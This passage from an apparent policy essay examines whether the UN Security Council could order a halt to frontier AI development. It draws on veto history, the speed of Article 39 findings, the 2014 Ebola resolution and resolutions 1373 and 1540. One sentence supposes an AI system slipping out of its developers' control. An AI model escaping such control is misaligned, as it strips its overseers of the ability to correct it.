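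The 2022 veto also blocked action that the Council had committed itself to take. In resolution 2397, adopted unanimously in December 2017, the Council decided that it "will take action" to restrict North Korea's oil supply further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one, but the action still needed a new resolution, which two permanent members vetoed. A trigger for an AI halt would be open to the same veto if it only committed the Council to act later.

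In March 2024 Russia alone vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the UN sanctions on North Korea. The panel closed because its mandate had to be renewed every year, but the sanctions stayed in force because they had no end date.

The second pair comes from the Arab uprisings. Protests against Muammar Gaddafi began in Libya in mid-February 2011, and his forces fired on the crowds. The Council unanimously imposed sanctions on 26 February. On 17 March, with Gaddafi's army approaching the rebel city of Benghazi, it adopted resolution 1973, finding that the situation "continues to constitute a threat" and authorising force to protect civilians. Ten members voted for the resolution, while Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained. The Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone, which made it awkward for Russia and China to block one.

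Syria's government was also shooting protesters, and the UN estimated that more than 2,700 people had died by early October. On 4 October the Council voted on a European draft that was far weaker than the Libyan texts. The draft condemned the repression and provided for the Council to consider its options, including measures under Article 41, after 30 days, but it imposed no sanctions and made no finding. Nine members voted yes, four abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it.

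Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that the Council could not consider Syria apart from what had happened in Libya, where NATO had used a mandate to protect civilians to help overthrow the government. China cited sovereignty and non-interference. Von Einsiedel and his co-editors agree that the dispute over Libya affected the debate on Syria. The complaint about Libya seems to have been sincere, but it does not fully explain Russia's vetoes. Syria was a Russian ally that bought Russian weapons and hosted a Russian naval facility, and Russia was still vetoing drafts on Syria in 2020, when hardly anyone was proposing a similar intervention.

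In September 2013, after Russia and the United States had agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, the Council determined in resolution 2118 that the use of chemical weapons there was a threat to international peace and security. In 2014 it found that the humanitarian situation in Syria threatened peace in the region. Al-Jbori therefore overstates the deadlock in writing that the Council never agreed that Syria met the threshold of Article 39. The permanent members could agree on parts of the war, but not on a finding about the government's conduct as a whole.

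The Haiti and Zimbabwe cases are a looser match, but in both, members argued about the finding itself. On 31 July 1994 the Council voted twelve to none, with China and Brazil abstaining, to authorise the removal of Haiti's military rulers. In Zimbabwe, President Robert Mugabe came second in the first round of the 2008 election, and his supporters then attacked the opposition so violently that its candidate withdrew from the run-off. An American draft resolution put to the vote on 11 July would have found a threat to peace and security in the region, banned arms sales, and imposed a travel ban and asset freeze on Mugabe and 13 others.

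Nine members voted yes, Indonesia abstained, and Russia, China, South Africa, Libya and Vietnam voted no. According to the United Nations review of the Council's work in 2008, the two vetoing governments, Russia and China, said they did not consider the situation a threat to international peace and security. China called it a domestic matter, and Russia accused the sponsors of taking the Council beyond its Charter role. South Africa, which was mediating, thought sanctions would wreck the talks.

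The difference seems to lie more in the politics than in the facts. Both governments had used violence to hold power against the result of an election, and both crises had sent large numbers of people across borders. Three days before the vote, Russia's president had joined the other leaders of the G8, a group of large economies, in a statement promising financial and other measures against those responsible for the violence in Zimbabwe. But Haiti's recognised president was in exile asking for help, while Mugabe was in office and had South Africa's protection.

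In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine. The invasion began on the 24th, and the next day 11 members voted for a draft that deplored Russia's aggression and demanded that it withdraw. China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Russia's ambassador, who was chairing the meeting because Russia held the Council's rotating presidency that month, declared the draft defeated. He had told the members that the text ignored the suffering of people in eastern Ukraine. Norway replied that in the spirit of the Charter a party to the dispute should have abstained. The matter then went to the General Assembly.

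An AI halt would resemble this case more than the North Korean one. It would mainly burden companies in the United States and China, and each of those governments would be voting on an order to restrain its own industry.

### How fast a finding comes

The Council can take from hours to years to make a finding. The table shows the time from the event to the first explicit finding under Article 39.

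| Event | Finding | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea invades South Korea, 25 June 1950 | Breach of the peace, 25 June 1950 | Same day |
| Iraq invades Iran, 22 September 1980 | Breach of the peace, 20 July 1987 | Nearly 7 years |
| Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | Breach of the peace, 2 August 1990 | Same day |
| Army overthrows Haiti's president, 30 September 1991 | Threat to the peace, 16 June 1993 | 20 months |
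| Mass killing begins in Rwanda, 7 April 1994 | Threat to the peace, 17 May 1994 | 40 days |
| North Korea tests a nuclear device, 9 October 2006 | Threat to the peace, 14 October 2006 | 5 days |
| Uprising begins in Libya, 15 February 2011 | Threat to the peace, 17 March 2011 | 30 days |

The Council does not always find a threat fastest in the gravest cases. Rwanda was among the gravest, with some 800,000 people killed in about 100 days, while the North Korean test killed nobody. Two weeks into the killing, the Council voted unanimously to cut its peacekeeping force in Rwanda to about 270 people. It found a threat only in mid-May, when it reversed itself and approved a force of 5,500.

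The type of event may explain some of the difference in speed. An invasion or a nuclear test happens at a known time and it is usually obvious who is responsible, while a civil conflict takes longer to understand. But the Council also responded at very different speeds to two invasions by Iraq, ten years apart and under the same leader. It found a breach of the peace within a day when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. After Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, it took nearly seven years to do so, by which time the war had killed hundreds of thousands of people.

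Relations among the permanent members had changed in between. In 1986 Britain's ambassador, John Thomson, invited his four counterparts to his residence to discuss how to end the war, according to von Einsiedel and colleagues. The five began to meet regularly, and the Council made its finding in 1987. By August 1990 Moscow and Washington were cooperating, and neither wanted to defend Iraq's seizure of Kuwait.

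The Council acted on Korea in June 1950 even though its permanent members were deeply divided. It found a breach of the peace on the day of the invasion, and two days later recommended that UN members help South Korea resist. It could do so only because the Soviet Union, which could have vetoed both resolutions, was boycotting its meetings in protest at the Taiwan-based government's hold on China's seat. The Soviet delegate returned in August, and the Council was soon deadlocked. Moscow came to regret the boycott, and no government planning an AI halt could count on a rival making the same mistake.

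Rwanda is a different kind of exception to the claim that the Council acts quickly when its permanent members agree. No permanent member cast a veto, but the United States, Britain and France agreed on staying out. The United States had just lost soldiers in Somalia and did not want another African mission, Britain was no keener, and France had close ties to the Rwandan government. The Council acts quickly only when its permanent members share a wish to act.

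Studies of larger numbers of conflicts mostly support this. Stojkovski cites an International Peace Institute study of civil wars between 1989 and 2006, which found that the first resolution came, on average, after about six months for wars in Europe, seven years in Africa, 12 in the Americas and 15 in Asia. The gaps are partly due to timing, because many of the wars outside Europe had begun during the Cold War, when the Council was not going to deal with them. But the study also points to the closeness of European wars to three permanent members, and to China's resistance to outside involvement in Asia.

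The severity of a crisis still has some effect. Michael Gilligan and Stephen Stedman, whose work Stojkovski also reviews, found that the UN was more likely to send peacekeepers as a civil war killed more people and lasted longer, and less likely to send them to countries with large armies. Suffering seems to build pressure for intervention over months and years, at least where intervening is not too risky. It does little to explain why the Council acts within days on one crisis and not on another. Such slow pressure would be of little use against a danger that might leave only weeks to respond, such as an AI system slipping out of its developers' control.

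### The hidden veto

A permanent member often does not need to vote no. If it tells other members that it will, they may drop the draft or weaken it until the member no longer objects. Diplomats call this a hidden or pocket veto, and the totals above do not include it.

Von Einsiedel and colleagues count only 12 substantive vetoes from January 1990 to June 2003, but they add that threats of a veto remained highly relevant over Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq. The count understates the veto's influence because it omits cases that never reached a vote. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without asking the Council for authority, because it expected Russia, and possibly China, to refuse. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain withdrew a draft resolution on Iraq after France said it would vote no.

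More recently, Council members spent several months of 2025 trying to agree on a resolution or formal statement about Myanmar's civil war. China and Russia resisted, and the Council ended the year with one press statement. According to the UN summary of a 2026 General Assembly debate, Myanmar's delegate complained that "de facto vetoes" had paralysed the Council's work on a conflict with 8,000 dead and 3.6 million displaced.

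Sponsors may also weaken a text in the hope of saving it. Before the Ukraine vote in 2022, the drafters changed "condemns" to "deplores" and removed a reference to Chapter VII, hoping that China would abstain. China abstained, but Russia vetoed the softer text. A narrower text succeeded on South Africa in 1977. On 31 October, France, Britain and the United States vetoed three drafts that would have gone further against the apartheid government. Four days later, all three voted for the arms embargo in resolution 418. The sponsors won their votes by limiting the finding to weapons and leaving out apartheid.

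Nobody knows how many draft resolutions have been abandoned in private because of a veto threat. *Living with the Veto* notes that a written record exists only if the sponsors circulate the draft as an official Council document, which they usually do only when they expect it to pass. A threat may be only a hint, and a government can always deny having made one. The paper proposes that a think tank or university keep a register of who threatened what, in which setting and over which text. This would be laborious, but it would document threats that otherwise leave no record.

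The number of conflicts that the Council passes over gives a rough upper limit on the number of hidden vetoes. It adopted no resolution on 17 of the 44 civil wars between 1989 and 2006, and none on ten of the 25 deadliest conflicts from 1989 to 2012. Hidden vetoes cannot account for all of these, because some governments did not want the UN involved, and in some cases perhaps nobody proposed anything. But the civil wars without a resolution tended to be in more powerful countries, with larger populations and armies, as one would expect if members were avoiding fights they thought they would lose.

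The nine-vote rule also keeps some no votes by permanent members out of the veto statistics. After Russia's veto on Western Sahara in October 2026, the Council voted on a Russian draft that would simply have extended the UN mission there for a year. It got three yes votes and 11 abstentions, and the United States voted no. Because the draft fell short of nine yes votes, the American vote does not count as a veto, as Lederer (2026) explains in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. With both drafts defeated, the 35-year-old mission's mandate was due to expire the next day. The drafts on Zimbabwe in 2008 and Syria in October 2011 each had exactly nine votes in favour, so either would have stayed out of the veto statistics if one supporter had abstained.

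Counting vetoes can also exaggerate how much the Council is blocked. Russia told the General Assembly in 2022 that many vetoes result from a "tactical struggle", in which sponsors put a doomed draft to the vote to make an opponent look bad. This claim is self-serving, but governments do sometimes want a rival's "no" on the record. Russia's two vetoes in February 2025 stopped amendments, not the resolution itself. Still, the count must understate the blockage much more than it exaggerates it, because sponsors lose time and goodwill in a public defeat but very little if they quietly drop a draft.

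### The case for the veto

The veto's defenders usually begin with the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which the United States never joined and where any member of the Council could block a decision. The Charter limited the power to block to five states, which made decisions easier and gave those five a reason to stay. Without the veto there would probably have been no UN. At San Francisco the American senator Tom Connally told delegates from smaller countries that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have torn up the Charter. He then ripped up his own copy of the draft.

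The deeper argument for the veto is that if a majority could order sanctions or an attack on Russia or the United States, the Council would either start a war between nuclear powers or issue an order it plainly could not enforce. *Living with the Veto* describes the veto as a safety valve that lets the permanent members restrain one another from overreach. On this view, the Council did not malfunction in February 2022, because it was never meant to be able to coerce Russia.

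I would be surprised if any realistic replacement for the Council could do without some protection of this kind.

 

But the veto covers far more than enforcement against a great power. The Ukraine draft that Russia vetoed contained a rebuke and a demand, but no sanctions or authorisation of force. Most vetoes since 1990 have protected someone other than the state casting them, such as Syria's government or Israel. Defenders of the veto can answer that action against a close ally might draw its patron into the conflict, and that was a reasonable worry in Syria, where Russian forces were fighting from 2015. That argument is much harder to make for Zimbabwe, and it does not work at all for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia.

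Several delegations at San Francisco also objected that the veto violated the equality of states, and that naming the permanent members in the Charter would freeze the 1945 distribution of power. Many governments now add that the permanent members use the veto to serve themselves while people die. Russia replies that the veto forces members to compromise. It sometimes does, as over South Africa in 1977, but only when the objecting government wants some kind of resolution. In October 2011 the sponsors of the Syria draft had already given up immediate sanctions, but the draft was still vetoed.

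Abolishing the veto would take an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify. Reformers have therefore asked for voluntary restraint. In 2015 France and Mexico began a declaration under which the permanent members would not use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states have signed it. A separate code of conduct commits its 130 supporters, when they sit on the Council, not to vote against credible draft resolutions to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. France supports both pledges, Britain supports only the code, and China, Russia and the United States have joined neither. Both pledges cover only atrocities, so they would not apply to a vote on halting AI development.

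## The 2014 Ebola resolution and the limits of non-military threats

On 18 September 2014 the Council determined for the first time that an outbreak of disease was a threat to international peace and security. The disease was Ebola, a viral fever that spreads through the body fluids of the sick and the dead. All 15 members voted for the text, resolution 2177, even though no army, armed group or government had caused the outbreak and there was nobody to sanction. The resolution is the obvious precedent for anyone who wants the Council to act on a danger that does not involve weapons, but it is a weaker precedent than the determination suggests, because the Council did not order any government to do anything.

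### The outbreak

The first cases appeared in a remote village in Guinea in December 2013. Guinea reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, in March 2014, and the virus soon reached Liberia and Sierra Leone. Guinea's government thought it had the disease under control in May, but new cases appeared in June. The Council's members expressed "deep concern" on 9 July, in a press statement on West Africa that mentioned Ebola only briefly.

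On 8 August WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease across borders. The director-general can make this declaration on the advice of an expert committee, and no government can veto it. But the declaration only allows the director-general to issue temporary recommendations, which are not binding. *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* (Burci and Quirin, 2014) describes them as authoritative guidance, since a state that goes further than WHO advises has to justify itself. Chan advised against general travel bans, but several governments closed their borders and airlines cancelled flights.

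By mid-September WHO knew of more than 5,500 infections and 2,500 deaths, and Chan called both figures vast underestimates. David Nabarro, who coordinated the UN's response, told the Council that cases were doubling every three weeks while the effort against them grew only linearly. According to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014), he thought the effort had to be 20 times larger to get ahead of the disease.

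Public order was suffering too. In August Liberian soldiers fired on residents of a quarantined slum in Monrovia, the capital. On 9 September Liberia's defence minister warned the Council that the outbreak "seriously threatened" the country's existence. A week later villagers in Guinea killed eight members of a team that had come to teach them about Ebola. Sierra Leone was at the time preparing to confine its whole population at home for three days. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that normally keeps its distance from armies, had asked governments to send military units.

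The epidemic ended in June 2016, after 28,616 reported cases and 11,310 deaths in the three countries.

### What the Council wrote

WHO's director-general has no formal way to put a subject before the Council, so a member had to do it. An analysis in the Global Observatory, a journal of the International Peace Institute, credits the American ambassador, Samantha Power. She used the UN's plan to shrink its peacekeeping force in Liberia as an occasion to discuss the disease. The United States also held the Council's presidency that September. On 15 September the Council postponed the troop reductions in resolution 2176, which expressed "grave concern" about Ebola, but the Council did not find a threat to the peace until three days later.

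Power announced that 130 countries had co-sponsored the draft, more than had co-sponsored any earlier Council resolution. The printed version that the UN Security Council (2014) reissued the next day lists 134 co-sponsors, including all five permanent members.

The Council makes its finding in one line of the preamble, which names the outbreak's "unprecedented extent" as the threat to international peace and security. The 13 numbered paragraphs that follow use mild verbs. The Council "encourages" three times, "calls on" four times and "urges" twice. It also expresses concern, commends health workers and makes a request of the Secretary-General. The word "decides", which usually marks a binding decision, appears once, in the standard closing line that keeps the subject on the Council's agenda. The text does not mention Chapter VII.

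The Council asked the three governments to speed up diagnosis, isolation and public education, and asked everyone else for field hospitals, laboratories, aircraft and trained staff. It urged states to follow WHO's recommendations and called on them to lift general travel and border restrictions. It also called on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the region, although the Charter gives the Council no power to bind companies.

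The phrase "calls on" sometimes introduces a duty, but this resolution fails almost every part of the International Court of Justice's test, from the Namibia case, for whether a resolution is binding. It is worded as a request, the Council invoked no article, and the speakers at the meeting treated the text as an appeal for help. A government could therefore ignore the Council and keep its border closed without breaking the law.

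### What followed, and what the resolution caused

The main commitments came before the vote. President Obama announced on 16 September that he was sending 3,000 troops to help in Liberia. Britain announced on the 17th that it would support 700 treatment beds in Sierra Leone. On the same day Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon wrote to the presidents of the Council and the General Assembly that he was setting up the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER). The Council's resolution did not mention the mission by name. The General Assembly endorsed the mission on the 19th in resolution 69/1, which asked Ban to take the measures needed to carry out his plan.

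Burci and Quirin point out that UNMEER was neither a peacekeeping operation nor a political mission, and that the Secretary-General deployed it under his own authority. Its job was to coordinate burials, case-finding, treatment and the work of other UN agencies. Its head, Anthony Banbury, told the Council in November that the mission had done several months of preparation in 30 days. People working on the response in Sierra Leone remembered it as slow and hampered by UN bureaucracy. Britain had co-sponsored resolution 2177, but its Ebola team in Sierra Leone was at first dismissive of UNMEER and preferred to work with charities and parts of the local government. The mission closed in July 2015.

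The resolution probably helped to raise money. Some 45 speakers spoke after the vote, many of them to announce contributions, and Obama and Power personally lobbied other governments for pledges. But at the Council's meeting on 21 November, Nabarro estimated that the UN system needed $1.5 billion up to March 2015 and was more than $600 million short (UN Security Council, *Peace and security in Africa*, 2014).

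By then the worst projections had not come true, and new cases were falling in much of Liberia. Banbury said the Council's attention had been "extremely important" in mobilising political will and resources. He may have been right, but his mission depended on the goodwill of the governments he was addressing. He and Nabarro both gave much of the credit to communities that had changed how they buried the dead and cared for the sick. They also reported that the response worked where responders applied it in full, which suggests that outside help mattered too. It is much harder to say how much of that help depended on resolution 2177.

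The travel bans are a clearer test, because the Council made a specific request that many governments did not want to follow. In November Burci and Quirin found compliance with WHO's advice uneven, especially on borders and flights. Australia, then a Council member, had co-sponsored and voted for the resolution, and complained at the meeting that blanket restrictions made it harder to fly in medical staff. In late October it stopped processing visas for people from the affected countries. Canada, another co-sponsor, did much the same a few days later. Some airlines kept flying, and the Council's appeal may have encouraged them, but Royal Air Maroc was already doing so before the vote.

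This evidence suggests that the resolution had a modest effect. It looks more like a result of decisions the US and British governments had already made than the cause of them, though it gave those governments a good platform for pressing others.

### Whether it was really a finding

Lawyers disagree about what the Council did when it called the outbreak a threat. Wilson, in *Collective Security, ‘Threats to the Peace’, and the Ebola Outbreak*, treats the statement as an ordinary determination under Article 39. The abstract of *The Human Security Dimensions of Ebola* places it "under Chapter VII". Diallo (2018), in *The Ebola Pandemic as a Threat to International Peace and Security*, is more cautious, noting that the Council never mentioned Chapter VII and offered only a "laconic sentence". Burci and Quirin think the sentence points to Chapter VII as the legal basis, but stress that it is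 in the preamble and that the Council took no enforcement action.

The Ebola resolution made a real finding of a threat to the peace, even though the finding is in the preamble and the text doesn't mention Chapter VII. The Council also put its findings on Somalia, Haiti, Libya and North Korea in preambles, and its 2001 finding on the Congo left out Chapter VII too. The Ebola resolution uses the standard wording, "determining" and "constitutes a threat", and the Council can make a finding without issuing orders. Those who call the finding political language are right about what followed, because it gave the Council access to its strongest powers and the Council didn't use them.

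Colombia co-sponsored the draft but told the Council that, although the outbreak could erode stability in some of the affected countries, it "cannot be characterized as a threat to international peace and security in general". It wanted the General Assembly to decide which body should handle the crisis. Wilson quotes the remark as an exception to what nearly every other speaker said. Colombia's support for a draft whose central line it rejected suggests that some sponsors thought they were agreeing to very little.

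Diallo worries that the Council could declare even a hypothetical danger a threat to the peace, take no forceful action, and still prevent the General Assembly from making recommendations about it. Article 12 of the Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a situation while the Council is exercising its functions there. In 2014 the Assembly acted the day after the Council did, and nobody objected. The worry would be more serious if a permanent member wanted to keep a subject away from the Assembly, though that member would still need nine votes for the finding.

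### The disease or the disorder

A more important disagreement for later cases is over whether the threat was the disease itself or the unrest it might cause. If it was the disease, the Council accepted that something can threaten the peace just by killing large numbers of people. If it was the unrest, the finding is much closer to the Council's earlier findings.

Burci and Quirin take the first view, writing that the Council had for the first time considered an outbreak "as such" to be a threat. The subject of the sentence is the extent of the outbreak, which supports their reading. But the reasons the Council gives in the preceding paragraph are political. Ebola was undermining the stability of the worst-hit countries, could reverse their progress in building peace, and "may lead to further instances of civil unrest". Rushton (2022), in *Can we rely on the Security Council during health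 emergencies?*, argues that members can agree on health resolutions only by framing them around a familiar security problem, which in West Africa was the risk to gains from earlier peacekeeping.

The speeches mostly support Rushton. France said the crisis was a threat to peace particularly because some of the countries were just emerging from conflict. Civil war had ended in Sierra Leone in 2002 and in Liberia in 2003, and UN peacekeepers were still in Liberia. In November Russia warned that the epidemic could reignite "dormant conflicts", and Chad complained that Ebola made it harder to carry out the UN sanctions that remained from those wars.

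Wilson finds six themes in the debates: the complexity of the crisis, its economic damage, the harm to people's health and food supply, the danger of its spreading, the shared interest in stopping it, and the risk to peacebuilding. He connects them to "human security", an approach that covers the safety of people as well as states. On the economic damage, Banbury reported in November that 46 per cent of Liberians who had been working when the outbreak began had lost their jobs, and that 10,000 schools had closed across the three countries. But speakers tended to cite such facts to explain why the region might become violent again, or why the disease might reach everyone else.

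The finding is best read as covering the disease in that setting. The phrase "unprecedented extent" ties the threat to the size of one outbreak and leaves smaller ones out. The wording also let each government vote for the interpretation it preferred. A member that favoured human security could say the Council had recognised disease as a threat, and Russia could say it was protecting a peace process.

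### Arguments over treating health as security

Just before the vote, Phelan, Gostin and Lucey explained in *A United Nations Security Council Resolution is Essential to Preventing the Threat* why health lawyers might want the Council involved. WHO's recommendations were not binding, its budget had shrunk, and the International Health Regulations gave it no authority to mobilise doctors, equipment or peacekeepers across borders. Much of the aid followed old colonial ties, with each donor helping particular countries. They argued that only the Council could order UN members to act and put one body in charge.

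The Council adopted the resolution they wanted, but it did not take command. Donors also still focused on their former colonies. Britain concentrated on Sierra Leone and France on Guinea, while the United States went to Liberia, which freed American slaves had founded. In November Banbury said Guinea had received less attention and money than its neighbours.

Critics think the security label does lasting harm. They argue that it draws money towards surveillance and vaccines for infections that might reach rich countries, and away from the clinics and staff that poor countries need every day. This criticism has some merit, but it applies to two decades of health policy, and one resolution is responsible for only a little of that. In West Africa in September 2014 the danger was neglect, and the label helped to attract attention to people who were dying for lack of beds.

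Rushton's objections are more practical. He thinks the Council is too divided to be reliable, acts too late, and lacks the right tools. It took up HIV/AIDS when almost 35 million people were already living with the virus, and Ebola more than a month after WHO's declaration. He sees no correlation between the quality of the international response to a disease and whether the Council discussed it, citing SARS and Zika as emergencies it ignored. A few cases cannot establish much either way, particularly since the Council tends to get involved when things are going badly. His point about tools is stronger, because sanctions are meant to change somebody's behaviour and cannot influence a virus.

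Wilson makes the same point but mentions an exception. The Council could use Chapter VII to impose binding travel restrictions to contain a disease. In 2004, a panel of experts advising the Secretary-General had suggested that the Council might help WHO enforce quarantines. In 2014, health officials wanted open borders instead. The Council could have ordered states to keep their borders open, but it only asked them to.

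After the epidemic, an expert panel from Harvard and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine recommended a permanent health committee of the Council, but governments never created one. Rushton is glad, because he thinks the Council is useful in a health crisis mainly because it is an outsider that rarely intervenes, so people notice when it does.

### Four comparisons

The Council has considered other non-military dangers before and since. Their wording shows how unusual the 2014 line was.

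| Text | What it says about the danger | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1308, HIV/AIDS, July 2000 | "If unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security" | Unanimous |
| Resolution 2177, Ebola in West Africa, September 2014 | "Constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Unanimous |
| Resolution 2439, Ebola in Congo, October 2018 | Grave concern about the outbreak, but no finding on it | Unanimous |
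| Resolution 2532, Covid-19, July 2020 | "Likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" | Unanimous |
| Draft on climate and security, December 2021 | Links climate change to the risk of conflict, but makes no finding | 12 for, 2 against, 1 abstention; vetoed by Russia |

The United States held the Council's presidency in January 2000 and used it to arrange the Council's first debate on a disease, HIV/AIDS. The resolution that followed in July mostly concerned peacekeepers, who could catch or spread the virus, and encouraged training and voluntary testing. Phelan and colleagues say that this resolution and resolution 1983 of 2011 rested on the principle that HIV/AIDS threatened international peace. That overstates the Council's position, because "may pose a risk" is much weaker than "constitutes a threat", and Burci and Quirin say the Council "shied away" from the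 stronger term. Phelan and colleagues also credit the two resolutions with leading to the Global Fund, which pays for the treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, but the fund began work in 2002, so the 2011 resolution cannot have contributed to its creation.

In August 2018 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in its north-east, where armed groups were attacking civilians and health workers. The Council adopted resolution 2439 on 30 October, when fewer than 200 people had died and nearly nine months before WHO declared an international emergency. Rushton's charge of lateness therefore does not apply here. The Council condemned the attacks and demanded safe access for medical staff. It had less need to declare a new threat to the peace, because it already classed the conflict in Congo as one and had a large peacekeeping force there. The resolution did not bring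 in pledges as Rushton says the 2014 one did, and the attacks continued. In April 2019 gunmen killed a WHO doctor in a hospital in Butembo.

Congo is now facing a far larger epidemic, of a strain that has no vaccine. Xinhua's *UN chief regrets lack of int'l attention to Ebola, calls for action* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called it the fastest-growing Ebola epidemic on record and complained of a "virus of indifference". By 25 August it had killed 2,744 people, about as many as WHO had counted in West Africa when the Council made its 2014 finding, and the UN's response plan was less than half funded. WHO (2026) put the toll at more than 5,400 by mid-November. The 2014 precedent evidently did not guarantee the same attention for the next great outbreak.

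WHO declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020. The Council first met on the pandemic in April and adopted resolution 2532 on 1 July, by which time more than 500,000 people had died. A quarrel between the United States and China caused the delay. Rushton blames American insistence that the text mention the virus's origin in China, which was the dispute in March. By May the two governments were arguing over WHO, which President Trump accused of favouring China. China wanted the resolution to mention WHO. The United States blocked a compromise that referred to it only indirectly, and the final text left it out.

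The Covid-19 resolution reused the phrase "unprecedented extent" from the Ebola resolution but called the pandemic only "likely to endanger" peace, which is the language of Chapter VI, not of Article 39. Covid-19 had by then killed about 200 times as many people as Ebola had at the time of the 2014 vote. The resolution was firmer about ceasefires, which it "demands" in all the conflicts on the Council's agenda, apart from operations against certain terrorist groups. Rushton found that only one party responded, a Colombian guerrilla group called the ELN, and Colombia's government turned down its offer. A second resolution, in February 2021, called for vaccines to reach countries in conflict, but doses were scarce, partly because several Council members had bought them for their own populations first.

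Ireland and Niger wrote the 2021 draft resolution on climate and security, which 113 states sponsored. It would have asked the Secretary-General to make climate risks a central part of the UN's work on preventing conflict and to report back within two years. It would not have limited any country's emissions. On 13 December Russia vetoed it, India also voted against it, and China abstained.

Russia argued that the draft would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one and distract the Council from the real causes of conflicts. India said climate policy belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every country has a seat, and not in a body where a few large historical polluters hold vetoes. According to Diallo, this dispute over which subjects belong to the Council and which to the wider membership goes back to the debates on HIV/AIDS. The 1992 summit statement had left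 the question open.

Supporters could fairly reply that Niger was asking the Council only to consider drought and failing harvests when it sent missions to places like the Sahel, not to negotiate emissions cuts. Russia had accepted something similar in 2017, when the Council unanimously recognised in resolution 2349 that climate change was affecting stability around Lake Chad. But in 2021 Russia and India rejected a rule covering every conflict, with no obvious limit on where it might lead.

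### Why Ebola got through

The Ebola outbreak began outside the permanent members' territory, so declaring it a threat to the peace embarrassed none of them and gave none of them reason to fear demands. Covid-19 was different because the outbreak began in China and the American government wanted that on the record. All the permanent members have contributed to climate change, and Russia's economy depends heavily on selling oil and gas. Any non-military danger that originates inside a permanent member's borders, as it would with frontier AI, is harder for the Council to declare a threat to the peace than Ebola was.

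The affected governments also wanted the Council involved. On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote to the Secretary-General asking for a coordinated international response, and their foreign ministers attended the meeting to support the resolution. China and Russia therefore had little basis for objecting that it interfered in those countries' internal affairs. But a request from affected states is not enough by itself. Niger and many small island states had asked for the climate draft, but it still failed.

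These conditions explain why nobody resisted in 2014, but not why the Council declared Ebola a threat to the peace. HIV/AIDS met both conditions in 2000, and the Council said only that it "may pose a risk". AIDS was killing far more people, but over years, while Ebola cases were doubling every three weeks in countries where the UN had spent a decade building peace. The United States had also already committed troops and wanted other governments to contribute.

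It mattered at least as much that voting yes committed governments to little. If the Council had written that it "decides" that all states shall lift their travel bans, Australia and Canada would have had to choose between their visa policies and a binding order, and so would the African governments that had closed their borders. Some of these governments might still have sponsored the draft, but it is hard to believe that it would have had 134 sponsors.

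## Binding rules against a general danger: terrorism and weapons of mass destruction

On 24 September 2014, the Security Council adopted resolution 2178, which ordered every member state to make it a serious crime to travel abroad for terrorism. The resolution is an example of Council legislation, which imposes general, open-ended duties on all states and does not depend on any one crisis. The Council has legislated in this way only a few times, beginning in September 2001, and nearly always against terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

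De la Serna Galván takes her test for legislation from the legal scholar Edward Yemin. A single body must issue the act unilaterally, the act must create or change a legal norm, and the norm must be general, meaning that it addresses nobody in particular and applies repeatedly. Most of the Council's bold measures of the 1990s fail this test. The settlement of Iraq's border with Kuwait, the order that Iraq disarm, and the creation of criminal tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia each dealt with one named situation, though some writers called them legislation.

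### Resolution 1373

The Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. All 15 members voted for it. The resolution treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace, and its orders named no country. Every state had to make financing terrorism a crime, deny terrorists safe haven, freeze their assets and bring them to justice.

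The Council took many of the financial provisions from a 1999 treaty that had not taken effect because only four states had ratified it. One vote made them binding on every UN member. The resolution did not define terrorism, a word whose meaning governments had argued over for decades. Each state could apply its own definition, which made the text easier to adopt but also easier to abuse against political opponents.

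Resolution 1373 has no end date. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a repost of UN News coverage, the Council met on 11 September 2026 to mark 25 years since the 2001 attacks. Members were about to adopt their first joint statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over references to specific groups and to new technology. Despite this difficulty in agreeing on a statement, the duties from 2001 still applied to all states without another vote.

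### What resolution 1540 requires

Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, applied the same method to a technology. Governments feared that terrorists would buy nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or parts for them, on the black market. Earlier that year, investigators had exposed a smuggling ring run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the founder of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. The main treaties on these weapons dealt mostly with what states did, and many states had never joined all of them.

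The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* opens by "affirming" that the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery is a threat to international peace and security. It cites a non-binding 1992 summit statement that had also called proliferation a threat, and that statement helped to justify the resolution's binding orders. The finding covers proliferation by anyone, including governments, while the orders mainly concern private people and groups.

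The first three paragraphs contain the main duties. States must not support non-state actors that try to get or use such weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, moving or using them, and from helping or financing anyone who tries. They must also track and guard weapons and related materials on their territory, police their borders against smuggling, and control exports and goods in transit.

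A footnote to the resolution defines three terms. "Means of delivery" covers missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry these weapons. "Related materials" includes equipment and technology that appear in the relevant treaties or on national control lists, so the resolution covers many goods with ordinary industrial uses. A "non-State actor" is a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned.

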